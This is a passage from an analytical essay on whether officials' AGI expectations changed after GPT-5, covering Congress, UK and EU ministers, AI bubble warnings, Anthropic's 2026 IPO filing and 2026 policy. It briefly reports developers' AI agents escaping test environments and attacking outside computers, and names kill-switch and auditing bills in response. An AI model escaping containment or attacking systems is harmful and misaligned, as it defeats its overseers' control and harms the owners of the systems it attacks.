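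Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, which Trump signed on 18 December. The act needed majorities in both houses, so it is stronger evidence of what Congress thinks than a bill with two sponsors. It requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyze where advanced AI is heading, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study what rivals are doing and work out how the military could use such systems while keeping people in control of them. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

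The order and its timetable fit best with the view that AGI was possible within a defense department's planning horizon, which can be a decade or more. If Clark was right that powerful AI could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, the Pentagon's report would arrive at about the same time as the technology, and legislators who fully believed him would have wanted it sooner. Had they believed Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", they might not have asked for the report at all, although a military also plans for things it considers unlikely.

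The provision is weak evidence of what Congress expected of AGI. Most members vote for or against the defense act as a whole, and it runs to thousands of pages, so few of them can have weighed this provision. Congress also drafts much of the act in the spring and summer, so the idea may well predate GPT-5. The provision's survival until December shows only that no one with the power to remove it thought GPT-5's launch had made it pointless. Trump's signature is even weaker evidence, because a president can't strike out single provisions and he had hundreds of others to consider.

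### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

Before any of these events, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the boldest official position on AGI. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

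A year later, the commission's November 2025 report put forward a different main technological ambition, a national "Quantum First" goal for the United States to lead in quantum computing and related fields by 2030. The AGI program was not among the report's leading recommendations.

This is a change of emphasis, since the commission did not say that AGI had become less likely or more distant, though it is the nearest thing to a retreat among these bodies. The commission writes new recommendations each year, and an old one doesn't lapse because the next report is about something else. It had also never given a date for AGI that it could push back. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had promoted the AGI program most visibly in the press, had moved to the State Department by the time the second report appeared, and his departure might explain the change just as well as GPT-5 would.

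### British ministers and the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary from July 2024 until September 2025, when both DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 were released. In December 2024 he told MPs that developers' voluntary promises about the safety of frontier models should become law. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he justified this by the "potency and capacity" of the coming technology, and thought no one could defend leaving such power to a voluntary code. He planned to copy the existing code into law without making it stricter, and to make the government's AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. He also wanted models made in liberal democracies to "get there first", but didn't define that goal or say when it might be reached.

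Kyle seemed to regard prediction as nearly hopeless. He told PoliticsHome that nobody he had met who was building frontier models could tell him what their technology would be able to do in three months' time. He still feared AGI. An MP later reminded the Commons that Kyle had warned that losing control of it would be catastrophic, though that warning was about how bad such an event would be, not how soon it might happen.

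Kyle's big speeches before and after GPT-5's launch were about growth. On 10 June, in *Peter Kyle’s speech at London Tech Week 2025*, he urged businesses to take more risks and described a £1 billion plan to increase Britain's computing power twentyfold by the end of the decade. On 3 September, in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, he called AI the "defining competitive advantage of this century". Neither speech mentions AGI. Since he had already left it out in June, its absence in September doesn't show that GPT-5 put him off the subject.

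The September speech does contain one claim about the pace of progress. Kyle said that the computing power needed to train leading AI systems had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and warned that Britain had to keep up. His own plan would not have done so. A twentyfold increase is about 4.3 doublings, since

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3,$$

and at six months each these would take a little over two years, whereas Britain was allowing itself about five. Kyle was at any rate still describing very fast growth four weeks after the launch. Like Sacks's forecast in May, though, his figure measures only what goes into AI.

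Two days after that speech, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved Kyle to the business department in a reshuffle and replaced him with Liz Kendall. Labour still hadn't produced the law that Kyle had promised. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported growing criticism of the failure. The Guardian had reported in February, before GPT-5's release, that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with Trump's administration, so GPT-5 was not to blame.

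On 10 September an MP raised both the promise and the danger of AI with Kendall and, citing Kyle's warning about AGI, asked whether she would deliver an AI bill. Kendall replied that she wanted people to benefit from AI and also to be protected, according to the copy of the parliamentary record published by Westminster Brief. She added, "It is early days in this job," and promised to act where necessary. She neither repeated nor disputed Kyle's warning.

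Kendall had been in office for less than a week, and it is normal for a new minister to avoid committing to a bill. She did not give her first speech on AI until January 2026, when she called it "the engine of economic power and of hard power" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). There is therefore little from her in the rest of 2025 to compare with Kyle's statements.

Her department did publish evidence about progress. In December the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February) released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on its own tests of leading models. The best models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from less than a tenth of the time in late 2023. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which is rapid but somewhat slower than METR's long-run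 figure for its own set of tasks. These findings came from civil servants who had tested models before their release and had no products to sell.

The institute's results don't support the idea that AI had stalled in the summer of 2025, but like METR's, they don't give a date for AGI. British ministers thus had better information about the speed of progress than most governments, but they said less about where that progress was leading than a US House committee did.

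### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was the only serving official in this group who gave both an old date and a new one. In May, von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, claimed that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that "we expect this to happen already next year". In the text, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she was arguing for a more flexible budget. Officials had designed the existing one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90 percent of it in advance, and she used AI as an example of what they could not have foreseen. Her argument for flexibility does not depend on 2026 being the right year. "Approach human reasoning" is also a much lower bar than AGI, since a model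 might reason nearly as well as people and still be unable to do most of their work. On 10 November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later more than 200 people had signed, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who helped write the letter. The letter, copied in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says she had relied on "marketing statements" by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. This is mostly right. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had requested documents on the source of the forecast, and L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission cited those three, scientific literature and Yoshua Bengio,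 a Turing Award-winning professor in Montreal. Amodei and Altman ran companies that develop frontier models and Huang ran the company that sells them chips, while Bengio was an academic with no such product to promote. Anthropic's influence is easy to see, because von der Leyen's year is close to the one Clark gave Congress a month later.

### Who held, who lowered and who can't be judged

There is no clear evidence that any of these officials pushed back a date for AGI after GPT-5. Hawley and Blumenthal still held that the government should prepare for AI beyond human control, and Congress took a similar position in the defense act. They kept the same policies, though some of them may have privately thought they now had more time to carry them out.

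Von der Leyen's case is less certain because the Commission explained where her forecast came from without repeating it. Her change from 2050 to 2026 is a real revision if her account of what officials believed in 2019 and 2020 is accurate, but it brought the date forward. She announced it in May, before GPT-5 launched, so she can't have been reacting to the launch. DeepSeek's R1 had come out four months earlier, but L'Indipendente doesn't include it in its list of sources.

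The review commission comes closest to having lowered its expectations, but the only evidence is that it turned to a different subject. It is impossible to judge whether Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran, Dunn, Kyle and Kendall changed their expectations, because their statements in June and September were about danger, competition or growth and gave no date or probability.

The legislation still counts against the explanation that Sacks and Krishnan said what they did because GPT-5 was decisive evidence. If it had been as decisive as Krishnan's "proven wrong" implies, it would be surprising that two senators from opposite parties proposed tests for superintelligence seven weeks after the launch, and that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to study AGI before the year ended. The comparison can't show how much the launch influenced any one person, and the legislators who write bills about superintelligence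 were already worried about it.

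## August to December 2025: talk of an AI investment bubble

On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England warned that shares in AI companies looked expensive. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the chair of the US Federal Reserve commented on the AI boom later that month. These statements were mostly about prices and profits rather than doubts about AGI.

### How a bubble relates to AGI

An asset is in a bubble when its price is higher than its future earnings can support. In the simplest case, a company earns the same profit $E$ every year and investors want a yearly return of $r$, so the company is worth

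$$V = \frac{E}{r}$$

AI investment can be a bubble even if developers go on to build AGI. Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return and expect an AI developer to earn $100 billion a year, so they pay $1 trillion for it. The developer builds AGI in 2028, but four rivals do the same within months and customers can easily switch. Competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models, and the developer earns only $20 billion a year. It is now worth $200 billion, a fifth of what investors paid, even though its customers may be gaining far more than it ever hoped to earn.

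If nobody builds AGI for 30 years, but the developer earns $100 billion a year from coding tools and office software, then $1 trillion was a fair price and there was no bubble.

Prices can also fall without bad news about earnings. If interest rates rise and investors want a 12 percent return, the same $100 billion a year is worth only $833 billion.

A bubble is therefore poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, but a crash could delay it by making money scarce. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Bank of England staff. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. If a crash slowed growth to twofold a year, it would take 6.6 years. An official who expected a crash would have some reason to predict a later date for AGI, but would need to argue that reduced funding would slow progress.

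### Altman's remark in August

Much of the talk of an AI bubble began with Sam Altman. At the dinner where he admitted that OpenAI had botched GPT-5's rollout, he told reporters that he thought investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". Roytburg reported that Altman also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and expected OpenAI to soon spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers. Altman was calling investors overexcited, so his remark doesn't show that GPT-5 had made him less hopeful about AI.

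Fortune (2025) credited him with triggering a sell-off in technology shares in late August. By October Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was also talking about an "industrial bubble" while insisting that the spending on AI would be worthwhile.

### The Bank of England's two assessments

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, decided on 2 October that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the five largest companies in the S&P 500 made up close to 30 percent of the value of that index of big American companies. This share was the highest in 50 years. With so much of the index in a few companies, a fall in AI shares would hurt almost anyone who owned it.

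The committee used two measures of whether shares were expensive. The S&P 500 cost 25 times the profits that its companies expected to make over the next year, which was high but below the peak of the dot-com bubble around 2000. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which compares prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, was close to its dot-com peak. This ratio makes any fast-growing company look expensive, because it counts years when the company was much smaller.

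The committee listed "disappointing AI capability/adoption progress" among several things that could bring prices down, along with more competition and shortages of power or data. It also warned about "conceptual breakthroughs" that would change how much infrastructure powerful AI needs. The committee did not estimate how likely any of this was, and it did not mention AGI. But a discovery that made AGI much cheaper to build could bring it closer and also ruin companies that relied on selling chips and data centers.

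Bank of England staff wrote in a post on 24 October, *All chips in!* (2025), that some leaders of the AI industry anticipated AGI this decade. The staff did not adopt this expectation themselves. They considered the speed of progress highly uncertain, and thought that AI shares might be overpriced if progress or adoption was slow, or underpriced if AI transformed the economy as much as some experts predicted.

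They counted 30 companies as AI stocks. These made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value, up from 26 percent in late 2022, and the typical one cost 31 times its expected profits for the next year, compared with 19 for the broader index. (The committee's figure of 25 is probably higher than 19 because it gives big companies more weight.)

It is possible to work out roughly what the gap between 31 and 19 requires. Suppose that in five years investors value AI companies like any others, at 19 times profits. For today's buyers to do as well as people who bought the broader index, ignoring dividends, AI companies' profits would have to grow by an extra factor of

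$$\frac{31}{19} \approx 1.63,$$

or about 10 percent a year faster than everyone else's. That is a demanding target, but a company could meet it by selling a lot of chips, cloud computing and software. Buyers of these shares did not have to believe in AGI, and doubts about the price did not have to be doubts about AGI either. The staff cited researchers at the Bank of Italy who had similarly found the valuations justifiable if the expected growth in profits materialized.

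The staff were more worried about debt. Large technology companies had mostly paid for data centers with their own cash, but Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028, of which $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside investors and lenders. The staff thought this would increase the danger to the financial system, because a fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, while a fall in the value of assets bought with borrowed money can also hurt banks.

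They treated the sell-off after DeepSeek's R1 as a natural experiment, because it showed how progress in AI can make AI shares fall.

### The IMF's comparison with the dot-com boom

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, compared AI with the internet of the 1990s when he presented the fund's economic forecasts on 14 October. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) lists the AI boom as one of four main risks to the world economy, alongside China's growth model, strained public finances and political pressure on central banks.

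He described two ways the boom could go wrong. In the foreword to the forecasts, the IMF's *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025), he warned that "lofty profit expectations" might go unmet, as often happens with important new technologies. Alternatively, the boom could continue and push up inflation until central banks had to raise interest rates. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000 for that reason. Shares might then fall even if AI was doing everything its makers had promised.

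Gourinchas did not expect a financial crisis like the one in 2008 and said he was not seeing "enormous links from the debt channel". Al Jazeera's *IMF says AI investment bubble could burst, comparable to dot-com bubble* (2025) reports IMF figures showing that investment rose by 1.2 percent of US output during the dot-com boom, while the rise linked to AI since 2022 was less than 0.4 percent.

The foreword doesn't mention AGI or discuss how capable AI models might become. Its one estimate of AI's benefits is that higher productivity could add 0.4 percent to global output in the near term, "under modest assumptions". The IMF was describing a cautious case for the next few years, so although the estimate is too small to account for the arrival of AGI, it isn't a prediction that AGI is far off.

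### Powell's answer

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was less worried about the comparison with the 1990s. At a press conference on 29 October, a journalist asked him how a sudden drop in technology investment would affect the economy and whether he saw lessons in the 1990s. Powell replied that dot-com companies had been "ideas rather than companies" and that there had been "a clear bubble", whereas the highly valued companies of 2025 had earnings and business models, according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025).

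*Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn't a bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) took this as a verdict that AI was not in a bubble. Powell was a bit more careful. When another journalist asked whether shares were close to being overvalued, he declined to judge, because setting asset prices was the market's job. He also said, "I don't know how those investments will work out." Earnings don't rule out a bubble either, since a company that makes $100 billion a year would still be overpriced at $3 trillion if its profits never grew and investors wanted a 10 percent annual return.

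Roytburg quoted a stronger case for the spending from Goldman Sachs. Its economists estimated that AI's productivity gains could be worth $8 trillion to the American economy in today's money, and pointed out that AI investment was under 1 percent of output, compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology booms. They were less sure which companies would profit, so particular AI shares could still be overpriced even if the $8 trillion estimate was right.

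Powell did not talk about AGI, and he mentioned AI's abilities only through their effects. He expected data centers to raise productivity, and said that many companies announcing layoffs were talking about AI "and what it can do", though he couldn't yet see an effect in new claims for unemployment benefits. He also doubted that interest rates much affected data center construction, because the companies expected long-run gains.

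### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower can't pay. Friar said it could lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against the same assets, Storyboard18 reported.

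Suppose a bank will lend $6 billion towards a $10 billion data center, because it doubts it could recover more if OpenAI failed. With a federal guarantee, it might lend $9 billion at a lower rate. OpenAI could then build more with less of its own money, and taxpayers would carry much of the risk of disappointing demand for AI.

Friar backtracked within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments. On 6 November Sacks announced that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that America had at least five major companies making frontier models and that "If one fails, others will take its place" (Newsio (2025) reproduces the post). Altman also denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centers and accepted that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. The next day, unnamed US officials told reporters that the administration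 had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks's reply fits his August post, which praised competition between American companies. The reply doesn't reveal how soon he expected AGI, because it is consistent with both short and long timelines. A government that thought AGI was two years away might want to rescue a leading developer so that China didn't get there first, but it would have less need to if four other American companies were just as close. A government that thought AGI was decades away would have even less reason to pay for a rescue.

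By 10 November Sacks had turned to Americans' distrust of AI, which he blamed on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors who, he claimed, had paid for a campaign of warnings about "Godlike" AI (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). This argument was closer to his August attack on doomers than to anything about share prices, and he again gave no date for AGI.

The statements that autumn differ in how much they had to do with AI itself:

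| | What the statement was about | AI capability | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee | Share prices and the risk to British finance | Disappointing progress as one possible trigger for a fall | No mention |
| Bank of England staff | The same, with more on debt | Rapid improvement so far, uncertain pace from here | Industry leaders' expectation of it this decade |
| Gourinchas | Growth, inflation and financial risk | Only as a gain in productivity | No mention |
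| Powell | Investment, growth and jobs | Only through productivity and layoffs | No mention |
| Sacks on the backstop | Whether the government would rescue a company | No mention | No mention |

The financial authorities assessed prices and gave no timeline for AGI, so their statements can't be revisions of a timeline. Sacks was the only person in the table who had publicly dismissed the excitement about AGI that summer, and he did not cite talk of a bubble to support that view. Krishnan's stronger claim about AGI came before most of the warnings about share prices.

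The question of public money returned in a different form in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government should own half of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, by then a former official, opposed the bill in June, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of federal stakes. Sacks still wanted the government to stay out of the companies' finances, whether they were doing well or badly.

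### Revenue and spending by November 2026

In 2025, outsiders had to rely on leaks and companies' own claims to judge whether AI developers could earn enough. Anthropic published detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The figures below come from two summaries of the filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*:

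| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | −$0.69 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |

Businesses went on to pay Anthropic large sums for AI, despite doubts in October 2025 that they would. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than twice its revenue in all of 2025, and it made its first operating profit in the six quarters that the filing covers.

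Many headlines instead gave the net loss for the first half of the year, $80.7 billion, as did *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could exchange for shares, and as investors' enthusiasm raised the company's value, the shares it owed them became more valuable too. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although Anthropic paid out no cash.

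A company can have strong revenue and still be overvalued. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* repeats a Reuters report that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The investors are unnamed, so the figure is uncertain. If it is correct, they valued Anthropic at about 32 times its second-quarter revenue and nearly 400 times its second-quarter operating profit, both annualized. Profits would have to grow many times over to justify that valuation.

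Anthropic has also signed large contracts for computing power. Kahawatungu totals the named ones at about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The contracts run for years, but even the lower total is about 14 times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz adds that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expected it to pick up again.

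The companies that build data centers look less secure than they did in 2025. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank's November review found that most of the big American cloud companies had negative free cash flow. They spent more on data centers and other investments than their businesses brought in, and had to cover the gap with debt and other outside money. The review cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

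This has weakened two of the reassurances from October 2025. Gourinchas saw no large risk from debt then, but the European Central Bank now warns that AI-related debt is opaque and that companies in the supply chain own stakes in one another and depend on each other's promises. Powell could say that interest rates hardly mattered while companies were building mainly with their own profits, but rates matter more to companies that have to borrow. The Bank of England's staff more accurately predicted that borrowing would grow and make a fall in prices more dangerous.

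After voters in the November midterm elections backed limits on data centers, AI shares had their biggest sell-off in months (Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two weeks later the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, fell 10 percent in a week. By then seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in combined value in about six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*. Nvidia's shares were 48 percent below their peak for the year, but rose sharply on 23 November when its board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive that month.

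The fall took the Nasdaq back to about its level at the start of 2026, which was three months after the Financial Policy Committee's warning. It therefore doesn't prove that the committee was right about prices in October 2025.

The index's fall is even weaker evidence of a slowdown in AI. Analysts and reporters attributed it to the votes against data centers, Nvidia's leadership crisis, rising interest rates and doubts about whether so much spending would pay off. None of these implies that models had stopped improving. In its filing, published between the index's October peak and its worst week, Anthropic warned investors that using AI in its own research might make its models advance faster than its safeguards.

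The sell-off could still slow AI down by making it harder to raise money, but Anthropic had not run short by late November. It raised $91 billion from its share sale in the week the Nasdaq fell 10 percent, and Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion. Together, those sums would cover only about a third of its named computing contracts, so it will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

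## 2026: what officials said as models improved

On 21 January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, said in Davos that the United States could lose the AI race in a "fit of pessimism". Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that Sacks was worried about regulation, including "1,200 different AI laws in the states" and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to stop building data centers. Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm.

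Pessimism in this sense is an opinion about whether AI is good for people, and it doesn't imply any particular view of when AGI will arrive. A pessimist may expect AGI in three years and fear it, or may think AI is a fad that wastes electricity. Sacks therefore neither repeated nor changed his August 2025 claim that AGI was "overhyped".

He resigned as czar in March and for most of the year was a former official who advised the president, though some news reports still called him czar in June. By the autumn he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*.

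### Claude Mythos and the reaction in Washington

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in Washington more than any other model that spring. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to it instead of selling it to everyone.

METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It tested the model in March, roughly 230 days after GPT-5's release, so we can ask what the earlier trends would have predicted. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which gives

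$$214 \times 2^{230/196} \approx 483 \text{ minutes},$$

or about eight hours. The quicker trend since 2023 gives about 12 hours, and the quickest, since 2024, gives about 21. Mythos was well ahead of the long-run trend. Nobody can tell from METR's result whether it also kept up with the quickest one, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May that progress on its cyber tasks was also running ahead of its earlier trend. Anyone who had taken GPT-5 for the start of a slowdown had good reason to reconsider by then.

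Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #166* in April that the White House was using Mythos widely and had in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies, partly because it feared the government would not get enough use of the model. The Pentagon had meanwhile blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government" (*‘It’s going to be fine’*).

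The same article cites a senior industry source, who said in September that the most worried advisers were Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. The source said both were concerned about an unchecked "intelligence explosion", another term for a rapid take-off, while most of the administration was "accelerationist". If the source was right, part of Trump's government took seriously the theory that Sacks had rejected a year earlier. But the source was anonymous, came from an industry that was lobbying on the subject, and was describing other people's views.

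Bessent's public position was milder. He favored modest, voluntary guardrails, and in September he announced talks with China about AI, with a proposal that each country notify the other of problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker's strongly partisan *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) says he had also helped plan a body to vet the safety of AI models, based on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. These positions do not commit him to a date for AGI.

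Officials cared about Mythos mainly because of what it could already do to banks, power companies and government networks. Vance's worry about cybersecurity in May 2025 did not depend on AGI, and it looked much better founded a year later.

### The June order and Krishnan's departure

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledged that advanced AI would "introduce new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

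The order created a voluntary system for examining new models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury would develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA would run the test, and a developer could ask in advance whether an unfinished model was likely to qualify. The government could examine a frontier model for up to 30 days, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

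The Los Angeles Times later described the administration as reckoning with AI's power "for the first time". The order went further than the Action Plan of July 2025, but it was only a partial reversal, because the plan had already called for research on controlling AI and the new system was voluntary. A secret benchmark measures what a model can do now, so the White House could think such a test necessary and still believe that AGI was decades away.

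In May, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan helped broker an agreement that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Arranging for the government to inspect models before their public release didn't contradict his earlier view that the idea of imminent AGI was "a distraction and harmful", because a model that finds security flaws faster than people can fix them is dangerous whether or not it can also do a lawyer's job. When he left at the end of June, he wrote that he would work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", which doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about AGI.

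Voluntary cooperation ended after ten days. On 12 June the office of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone for about three weeks. The company complained that it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. Sacks, who no longer had a White House job, defended the administration the next day and wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The directive was much harsher than anything in the earlier order. Without an explanation from Lutnick's department, it is impossible to tell what officials thought the models might do.

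### September: Trump's "hoax" and Sacks's reply to developers

Over the summer, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers. Much of what officials said that autumn was a response to those incidents. Some developers then called for a slowdown.

Trump dismissed fears about AI. When a reporter asked about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, he replied, "It's going to be fine." Asked two days later about the speed of AI progress, he said his only concern was that America might not win. On 14 September he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*). In a phone call to a technology conference in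 Los Angeles, he repeated the word "hoax" but conceded that "we have to be careful" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*).

Trump was predicting what AI would do to people. He did not say that AGI was far off, and someone who expected it within a year could agree with everything he said. Trump talks about winning in many contexts, so his post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" doesn't establish what he believes about AGI, but if anything it suggests that he didn't think AGI was far off. The post makes more sense if the AI race has an end and the winner gains a lasting advantage. Krishnan's view a year earlier that "the metric is market share" implies a different kind of race, since companies can gain and lose market share forever.

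Sacks answered the developers on X as an outside adviser. He supported any company that chose to slow down because it feared its unreleased models, according to the Los Angeles Times. But he told the developers to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, an antitrust exemption, or a regulator whose approval would protect them from lawsuits. He said the companies would face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their wish to slow down was not purely altruistic.

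This argument is more careful than his August 2025 post, which disputed the doomers' theory of how AI would develop. This time he granted, if only for the sake of argument, that the models inside the companies might be frightening, and disputed what the companies wanted from the government. His fear of a "cartel" resembles his fear in 2025 of an alliance between a dominant company and the state. The obvious weakness in his reply is that a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, which is why the developers wanted to act together. He gave no new estimate of when AGI would arrive or how fast progress would be.

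### Congress

Members of Congress went much further than the White House. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that they wanted to let the government block the release of AI models it considered unsafe, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for agents.

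Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more reluctant. He wanted to make sure models were safe, but opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. It was unclear whether he would let the House vote.

Nathaniel Moran is the only member of this group with a useful earlier statement. At the House hearing in June 2025, he said that AI systems would "soon" be able to do their own research and development. In July 2026 he and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Moran clearly hadn't decided after GPT-5 that the danger was remote. But neither his 2025 statement nor the emergency bill gives a date, so his steady concern doesn't establish that his timeline shortened.

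### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use the new name on their websites and in reports and other official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that, under the order, the new name covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI.

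The executive branch's legal definition of "super intelligence" covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, such as a program that recommends films, as well as frontier models, so the new name is not a forecast. The White House claimed that the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", which is at most a boast about existing models. NPR's reporter, Huo, described the change in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* as an answer to what Trump saw as a branding problem.

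Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that "super intelligence" was already a term of art, and researchers still use it in the older sense. A federal official who says after September 2026 that "super intelligence is here" may therefore mean a historic breakthrough or just a chatbot. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition to Congress. In late November Trump also claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the term mandatory. Bloomberg noted in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, that compelling companies to use it might violate their right to free speech.

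### The accord and the task force

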